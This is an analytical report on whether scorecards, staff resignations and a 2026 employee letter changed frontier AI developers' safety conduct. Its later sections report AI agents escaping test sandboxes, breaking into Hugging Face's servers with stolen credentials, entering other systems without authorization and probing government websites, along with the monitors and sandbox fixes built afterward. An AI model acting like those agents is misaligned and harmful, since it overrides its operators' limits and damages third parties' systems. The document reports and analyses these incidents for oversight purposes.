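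The timing and the precise request both suggest that the Index had some influence. However, Anthropic had already made a voluntary commitment on whistleblowing in its safety framework before the institute gave its advice, and California passed SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections, later in 2025. The Index may only have hastened what Anthropic would have done anyway. The other three companies received the same advice and had the same year to act on it, but none had published a full policy, though Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed some details, partly through the survey.

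Companies have also become more willing to answer that survey. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer it in mid-2025 but did for the December edition. The institute then advised Meta to do the same, and Meta did in 2026. It is fair to credit the graders for this, since nobody else was asking companies to answer. But answering is about the easiest thing a company can do to please them, and the effect can wear off. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026.

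xAI's case shows how criticism can produce paperwork without much restraint. In July 2025 the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. Its own framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The same month, the institute urged xAI to publish its tests in future model cards and to bring its draft framework up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. By December xAI's grade for risk assessment had risen from F to D, which suggests that reviewers had more to look at.

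The framework, by contrast, became weaker. Stelling and colleagues compared the final version, which xAI published in August, with the February draft. The draft had set specific capability thresholds, one of which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of its hacking ability, but the final version omitted them. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the safeguards, and changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to a statement that xAI "may" do so. Yet the Future of Life Institute listed the framework's publication as progress, and xAI's grade for safety frameworks stayed at D+ until 2026, when the reviewers lowered it to a D.

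Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026 looks more substantial. Its grades rose in four of the five domains whose indicators had not changed, and reviewers noted more internal and external testing, a more detailed framework and rewards for outsiders who find catastrophic flaws. The new indicators did not help Meta, because the institute added both of them to current harms, where Meta's grade fell. xAI's collapse alone does not explain the rise either, since Meta's score of 1.32 would have been enough for fourth place in December too.

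However, part of the gain was automatic, because answering the survey is itself an indicator under information sharing, the domain where Meta improved most. The Future of Life Institute gives two other reasons for change at the company. Reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a leadership reshuffle, and Meta was one of five developers that updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The new leaders and laws could have produced most of the change without any scorecard.

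The eight companies graded in both of the last two editions received a total of 40 grades in each, across the five domains that kept the same indicators. Between December 2025 and July 2026, 10 of these grades rose, 19 fell and 11 stayed the same. The fall is partly a matter of judgement, because two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined, and reviewers may expect more of companies as their models become more powerful. But the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that regular grading steadily pushes companies to improve.

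A separate index of corporate openness shows a similar pattern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) followed six companies over three years, and Zhu summarizes its finding as an initial improvement followed by a decline. Some of the losses came from companies withholding all or part of the information they had disclosed on the same items in 2024. Meta, for example, still named the type of hardware it had used for training but no longer gave the amount. All nine companies that the index covered in both 2024 and 2025 prepared their own reports for it in the first year, but only seven did in the second.

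Companies have done less about the more demanding requests. The Future of Life Institute has asked in every edition of its scorecard how companies intend to control AI that surpasses human abilities, and none has scored above D+ for existential safety. Another example is human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much an AI model helps people carry out a dangerous task. They require recruiting participants and supervising them, often for weeks. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only such trials on biological risks. A year later the institute found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship model being graded.

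Outsiders seem to achieve more when a company lets them examine its systems. OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after an outside evaluation that METR reported in October 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for rigorous third-party assessment, cites earlier evidence that such work has uncovered safety and security problems, which developers then fixed. Evaluators with access can identify specific faults for engineers to repair, while reviewers who have only the published documents will mostly find problems with the documents themselves.

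### Objections to the grades

Critics can fairly object that scorecards reward documents more than safety. A careful company that publishes little may score below a careless one that writes well, and Stelling and colleagues concede that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. They reply that developers should publicly document the practices being assessed, and that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell which companies are careful. Detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, which they consider part of accountability.

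The Future of Life Institute tries to grade companies on their conduct as well as their documents. For risk assessment, it counts only tests that companies have run, not ones they have promised. Its reviewers also marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though the company had a reasonable whistleblowing policy. But the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that their official statements are true. It also cannot assess some important protections, such as how much a company spends to secure its model weights.

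Another complaint is that the graders have an agenda. One of the Index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company that opposes such a ban on principle can lose credit for that. Another indicator covers the company's record on AI safety laws, and one of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that then came third of twelve in its ratings.

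SaferAI discloses this and publishes a quotation and its reasoning for each of its 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its place. The institute defends its grades by saying that it uses outside reviewers, chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and publishes the evidence they saw. It keeps their individual grades confidential to encourage candour, so readers can't tell whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's grade.

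Comparing different graders is more reassuring, at least about the leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in the latest Index, SaferAI's ratings and the White House study, even though the three used quite different methods. The order below them depends on what the graders measure. SaferAI puts Meta's framework just ahead of Google DeepMind's, while the Index, which covers much more than frameworks, has always placed Google DeepMind well above Meta. A buyer or job applicant can put some trust in the top two places but has little reason to rely on small gaps lower down.

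Another doubt about scorecards is that their standards may be unrealistic. Even the top-graded company gets only a C+, and a company that cannot hope for a good grade has less reason to try for one. Stelling and colleagues answer that companies could earn much better marks just by adopting the best provisions in each other's frameworks. For existential safety, the Future of Life Institute says companies can either present a credible plan for controlling superhuman AI or make clear that they do not intend to build it.

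Low marks for every company also weaken the sanction, because no company stands out as worse than the rest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), for example, reported the July results mainly as a story about an industry backing away from its commitments, including those to pause development, and treated the ranking as a detail. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also focused on the industry as a whole. He said of the July 2025 grades that self-regulation was not working and that AI needed binding standards like those for medicine and aircraft, and in Fortune (2025) he blamed the December grades on a lack of regulation.

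Campaigners can also use grades. Wang and colleagues cite research on an older scorecard that rates technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights. The researcher read the graders' internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the scorecard had helped social movements by giving them clear, newsworthy information for their campaigns.

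## What happens when employees resign or speak out?

Employees can see much of what outside graders have to guess, such as which tests a company skipped and how its managers answered an objection. The company also depends on their work. Since 2023, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have several times resigned or complained in public. They once forced a board to reverse its decision within five days, but most of their safety warnings have drawn far more attention than action.

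### Why staff have leverage

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and when one of them resigns, the company may lose that expertise to a rival. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start their company in 2021, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). They took enough expertise with them to build what is now OpenAI's chief competitor.

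Staff also know things that would embarrass the company if they became public, so they raise the chance of exposure even if they say nothing. A manager who suspects that a colleague would object to skipping a test, and might tell a journalist, has a reason to run the test.

People are more likely to believe employees who give something up to speak out. Suppose, with invented figures, that the public sees a 20% chance that a developer is careless. A researcher there would have a 30% chance of resigning in protest if the developer were careless and a 5% chance if it were careful. If the researcher resigned in protest, the public should raise its estimate to 60%. The researcher risks less by complaining anonymously, so might do so 60% of the time at a careless company and 40% of the time at a careful one. That complaint should raise the estimate only to about 27%.

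The money employees can lose by speaking out makes their warnings credible, but it also keeps most people quiet. Researchers receive much of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, in stages. Someone with $4 million of shares vesting evenly over four years gives up $3 million by leaving after the first year. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report from August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that people join for the wrong reasons, and interviewers now ask candidates a blunt question about money.

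Employees who own shares are also investors, so a researcher who publicly warns that the company is dangerous may reduce the value of their own savings and their colleagues' savings. Confidentiality agreements add a legal risk. A developer with thousands of staff and many applicants can also usually replace one critic.

### November 2023: the staff defeat the board

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors ran the nonprofit that controlled the company and owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to shareholders. They gave the staff almost no further explanation. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as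 a director had voted to dismiss Altman.

The employees' threat to leave OpenAI was credible because they risked little by carrying it out. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had offered Altman a job, and the signatories wrote that it had assured them of jobs for everyone. That removed the usual collective-action problem, in which each employee fears being the only one to leave.

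Staying without Altman, by contrast, could have cost employees a lot of money. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. As a hypothetical example, suppose an employee hoped to sell $1 million of shares and thought the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead with Altman and a 30% chance without him. His return would raise that employee's expected proceeds from the sale by $600,000. Many of the signatories were also loyal to Altman or angry with directors who would not explain themselves, and we cannot separate these motives using the letter alone.

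Late on November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and the share sale later went ahead. Investors had pressed for the same outcome, so pressure from staff was not the only cause. But the directors had no way to counter that pressure, because the company would have been worth very little without its employees.

The employee revolt that reversed Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is the clearest case of staff pressure changing a frontier developer's conduct, but it had no obvious safety benefit. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to worries about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that May that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety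 processes. Whichever account is right, the employees had overruled the board responsible for putting the mission ahead of commercial interests. Any later board that considered removing a popular chief executive would have to expect the same response.

### May 2024: OpenAI drops its exit terms

Six months later, Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jan Leike, resigned from OpenAI. They had led a team studying how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

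The same week, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused anyway, and said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman apologized publicly and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Six days after the story appeared, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise.

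OpenAI changed its exit terms within a week but did not restore the safety team or the computing power it had promised the team. The exit terms were easier to fix because dropping them cost little and former employees could check that OpenAI had done so. They also threatened the equity of every current employee and recruit. Staff, like the investors Armour and colleagues studied, may react less strongly to harm to third parties, which is the main danger when safety research lacks computing power.

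The release made it easier for former employees to speak. On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies, six of them anonymous, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the risks of AI. They argued that the companies knew a great deal about those risks but had little obligation to share it. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these cover illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

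The letter's signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied by listing channels it already had, including an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. Its spokesperson also said that 92% of the Fortune 500 used its tools and would not do so if the models were unsafe. Such adoption is weak evidence about the risks in the letter, because many of them would fall on third parties.

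SB 53's whistleblower provisions later supplied some of the legal protection that the signatories had found lacking.

### September 2026: a resignation that colleagues endorsed

Researchers who had worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic left with public warnings in February 2026, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic seven months later reached a far larger audience. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

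Coxon posted this just after 5 p.m. in California on Tuesday, September 8, according to the time X encodes in each post's ID number. MPR News also gives Tuesday, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, gives Monday.

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and none of his shares would vest until he had been there for six. He told Axios, in another *Scoop* by Mills (2026), that he therefore had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. This answers a common suspicion that AI researchers call their products dangerous to make them sound powerful. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his warning put their value at risk too, because he had accused OpenAI of the same recklessness. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said he was leaving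 the industry, so he was not promoting a new employer.

Even so, one resignation from a large company proves little. Suppose each of a company's 3,000 employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of quitting in public protest for purely personal reasons. The chance of at least one such resignation a year is then 95%, however careful the company is. A protest is stronger evidence when colleagues who have no plans to leave agree with it.

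Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote the same night that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees of AI companies were more concerned. He said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

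Both men kept working at Anthropic after saying more in public than many companies would tolerate. Their candour was useful to outsiders because the person responsible for a problem had confirmed that nobody at the company had solved it. The risk estimate was less surprising. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent had already put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

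By the next day, Coxon's post had more than 115 million views. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Lori Trahan called on Congress to act (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). Some commentators wondered whether the warning would disrupt Anthropic's upcoming public share sale, which went ahead in November.

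It is much harder to find a decision at Anthropic that the resignation changed. Anthropic and OpenAI had already paused some of their work over the summer, after their models broke out of test environments, and Anthropic had already announced steps to put safety ahead of speed. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners under pressure. He objected to the race itself and to private companies running it. Anthropic could not have met that objection with a change to a test or a contract, like OpenAI's change to its exit terms.

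### October 2026: ignored warnings, a resignation and three dismissals

Two OpenAI employees privately told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. In July 2026, months after that warning, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives described the warning in a letter to Altman, citing the New York Times.

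OpenAI later built new monitors and said that, when run on the records of the breach, they flagged the problem more than 30 hours ahead. This test makes the monitors look somewhat better than they are, since the company designed them after it knew what had gone wrong. Still, the employees had identified a weakness that OpenAI could fix, and it acted only after the breach. Their complaint failed even though it was precise, came from people who understood the system and reached those with the power to act on it. Delaying a launch would clearly have hurt the company, and the employees had apparently not threatened to do anything that would hurt it more.

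David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. He wanted rigour like that of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

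Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. The company releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. He argued that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes these passages from TechCrunch's report. OpenAI answered that it continued to strengthen its safety practices, but gave no sign of changing the method, on which its release schedule depends.

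Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired. OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak said the company told him orally that it was firing him over how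 he communicated with METR, but he wrote that "talking to METR was my job".

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in more detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter published on October 8. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to promise to keep their models' reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes. The three denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site and said they had not acted outside their jobs.

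Later reports added that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found messages set to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Disappearing messages are a common precaution, but they also prevent an employer from confirming that nothing confidential was shared. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confirming this, because it can hardly give outside evaluators broad access to its systems if it cannot trust its own staff to follow the rules for sharing information. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the policies, the evidence and how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things.

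The dismissals may discourage others from speaking even if OpenAI was justified. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak and could only guess what was allowed. If employees do not know which conversations broke the rules, their safest course is to avoid talking to outsiders at all. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules for working with outside safety groups, as the three asked.

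They also urged OpenAI to keep its public promises to outside evaluators. In September Altman had promised them ongoing, employee-like access, and the researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to back away from that promise. OpenAI did not cut ties with METR immediately. Two weeks after the letter, METR reported on its tests of the company's internal monitoring, though it had tested the system as it stood in July.

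Korbak and colleagues ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a line that employees had posted in large numbers in 2023 while campaigning for Altman's return. Three years later, employees argued about the dismissals, but no mass threat to leave emerged. The financial incentives had reversed. In 2023 a revolt protected the employees' share sale, but in October 2026 OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market, reportedly at a value of more than $1 trillion, and a revolt could only have put the listing at risk.

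House Democrats took up the researchers' case on October 29, asking Altman to promise not to fire staff for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by November 13. A resignation or dismissal can therefore lead legislators to question a company, even when its managers do not reconsider the original decision.

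### Who stays behind?

Each protest resignation also changes who is left to object next time. If a team of 100 has 20 people who are seriously worried about safety, and ten of them resign and are replaced by ordinary recruits, one of whom is seriously worried, the team then has 11 worried members. The next internal petition would have about half as many likely supporters.

Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He was a critic of the company estimating from outside, and some of the staff may have left for better jobs. But if his estimate was roughly right, OpenAI lost many of the people best able to recognize a bad decision within a few months.

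People who leave often join a competitor. Leike went to Anthropic within weeks, and Coxon did the same before quitting the industry. The investment firm SignalFire, which tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. These figures suggest that OpenAI had more trouble keeping people than its closest rival, but they do not show why people moved. Anthropic was also growing fast and could offer shares that were rising in value.

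Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. This is weaker evidence of high turnover than it appears. It would be true even if nobody had ever left, because the company has grown from hundreds of people to thousands since he joined.

If worried researchers gather at one company, it may become more careful while its rivals become less so. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but believed they had to build powerful models first. This is one person's impression, but it shows why concentrating worried researchers at one company may achieve little. The more careful company gains talented people and can build powerful models sooner, and its rivals lose people who might have slowed them down.

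Some critics return with more power than they had as employees. Paul Christiano, who led research on aligning language models at OpenAI until 2021, joined its nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A month later, Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to that committee, among others. A director can question executives without risking a salary or unvested shares, but directors can lose their seats when staff side with the chief executive, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

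Employees may also have less bargaining power in future. Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months; his own estimate ranges from several months to several years. A walkout would do less damage to a company whose models did most of its research, and fewer people would know enough about the company's work to warn outsiders.

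## Did public and staff pressure make companies pause training in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their training in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI did so again in late September. The dates and details suggest that they paused mainly because their models had got into other organizations' computers without permission, and the companies needed time to repair the systems that had let this happen. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to a public letter about slowing down, which more than 1,100 AI employees had signed in July. Public and staff pressure explains more about what the industry's leaders said in September than about the pauses.

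### The break-ins

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it problems to solve in a sandbox, a virtual computer cut off from other systems. During one such test in July, OpenAI's models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, looking for help with the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model the company never meant to release. The test ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and without the monitoring the company applied to much of its training.

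Hugging Face reported a break-in on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on July 21. The break-in was public before OpenAI's leaders knew that their models had caused it, although in late May one team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without authorization. A testing environment run by another organization had internet access by mistake, although Claude had been told it had none. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case. In its test, the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model had gone beyond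 what the testers allowed. These dates come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) puts both reports in late July.

### What the letter asked for

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure and two days before Anthropic's. Counts of its signatories vary with when they were made. Stan (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter's website showed 1,171 at one point, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 by July 29, and SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* later reported more than 1,300.

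The signatories feared that AI systems would soon do much of the research that produces better AI, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated research advances. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They turned to the government because every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment beside his signature that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

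The signatories did not threaten their employers or demand anything of them, unlike the OpenAI staff who had threatened to leave in 2023. Some signatories ran the companies themselves. Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Altman did not sign, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, but he said in an interview published the same day that developers might have to slow down voluntarily.

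OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Endorsing the letter was a small concession for the two companies, because they had already taken much the same position in June. In a memo quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, Altman and Pachocki had proposed an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown when needed.

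### The summer pauses

Both companies mainly paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Its tasks often involve running code and using software tools, so a model can break out during training as well as during a test.

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more restricted version fairly quickly and then reviewed the remaining work case by case. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release.

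A second worry was about Astra, OpenAI's next major model. On August 7, the company concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It publicly announced that it was pausing parts of the work on Astra but would eventually release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that this might be the first public case of a developer slowing a model's development specifically over cybersecurity.

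OpenAI gave its full account only on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the two-week pause had ended. Some reports made it sound as if the pause were just starting. For example, the briefing in Modern Action's *OpenAI pauses parts of training after AI-agent breach* (2026) described the two-week training slowdown in the present tense.

Anthropic also paused work before telling the public. It suspended outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It announced these pauses on August 31, after most of the work had resumed.

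| Pause | When it took place | When announced | What stopped | State of the work when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first | Two weeks, begun by August 4 | August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Pause over, but the largest planned run and many Astra tasks still on hold |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, mainly in August | August 31 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models; hacking tests | Mostly resumed, but some high-risk training environments still on hold |
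| OpenAI, second | About September 25 to October 1 | About September 25 | Training of the latest models | Pause just begun |

Much of the companies' work continued during the pauses, and Mills and Sabin (2026) observed in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that neither company was stopping. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On August 26, OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Two days later, it began training a stronger model.

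The pauses did lead to substantial fixes. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and cut its riskier research off from the internet. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which its more capable models use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the monitor raises its most serious kind of alarm and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

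Anthropic addressed weaknesses that the incidents had exposed. It built a monitor that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to keep the internet off by default, check the sandbox before each test and state the limits of the exercise in the model's instructions.

### September's calls for a slowdown

On Saturday, September 12, four days after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that AI agents acting on their own could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, agreed within an hour. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Eastern time, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, agreed that evening.

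Staff and public pressure clearly mattered. 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage, says that the uproar over posts by Coxon and Hubinger prompted the industry's leaders to respond. The leaders also had to think about the midterm elections, which were 51 days away, and members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI.

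The leaders had agreed on slowing down, but not on how much or who would check. Amodei said American companies could not slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the calls for a slowdown were either "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the leading companies, or an election-season trick.

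Anthropic soon promised to give independent evaluators access, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). At the same conference where Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, urged developers to move as fast as they could. Investors also seemed to take the prospect of a slowdown seriously. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reported that share prices fell that Monday.

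Sacks's dare was a reasonable test, and OpenAI's response was unimpressive. Thirteen days after Altman's post, the company was still training its latest models. It stopped because of new incidents.

### OpenAI's second pause

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Within hours it decided to pause training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Separately, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

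BNN Bloomberg's later report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), traces the pause to a more specific event in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Both accounts may be right. The new escape gave OpenAI a technical reason to stop, and the disclosure about government websites would have made it embarrassing to continue. The September escape also suggests that the summer's repairs were not enough.

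During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after about six days, with internet access barred. It did not announce that training had resumed until October 23, and by then it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The pauses delayed Astra, but a version was publicly available by late November.

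### Which explanation fits best?

The incidents are the best-supported cause of all three pauses, because they explain both when the companies paused and what they fixed. OpenAI said it first paused because of the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability. Anthropic told Mills and Sabin that its pauses gave it time to add live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. What the companies did during the pauses is consistent with these explanations, although companies prefer to describe their decisions as responsible engineering.

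Supporters of the letter gave it more credit for the pauses. Nolan reports that some in the industry considered them a direct result. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked on X whether this was a "Pacing the frontier success story" and wanted companies to act next time before any loss of control.

The letter may not have prompted OpenAI's pause. It came out on July 28, three weeks before OpenAI announced the pause, but the pause could have begun before the letter appeared. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models on July 20, and a two-week pause that was over by August 18 must have begun by August 4. Half of the 16 possible starting dates fall before July 28. The letter also had a different concern. Its signatories were worried about AI speeding up AI research, whereas the companies stopped tests and training from which a model might escape.

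Employees of Google and Meta also signed the letter, but by early September the leading developers that had disclosed pauses were OpenAI and Anthropic, the two with break-ins to investigate. This suggests that the break-ins influenced the decisions to pause more than the letter did. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI and Anthropic were also the two companies that had endorsed the letter.

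The letter may still have made it easier to pause. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI developer Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A manager who had worried that colleagues would resent a delay could now see that many of them, including senior ones, took slowing down seriously. If so, the letter made managers less likely to be penalized for caution, though it did nothing to penalize recklessness.

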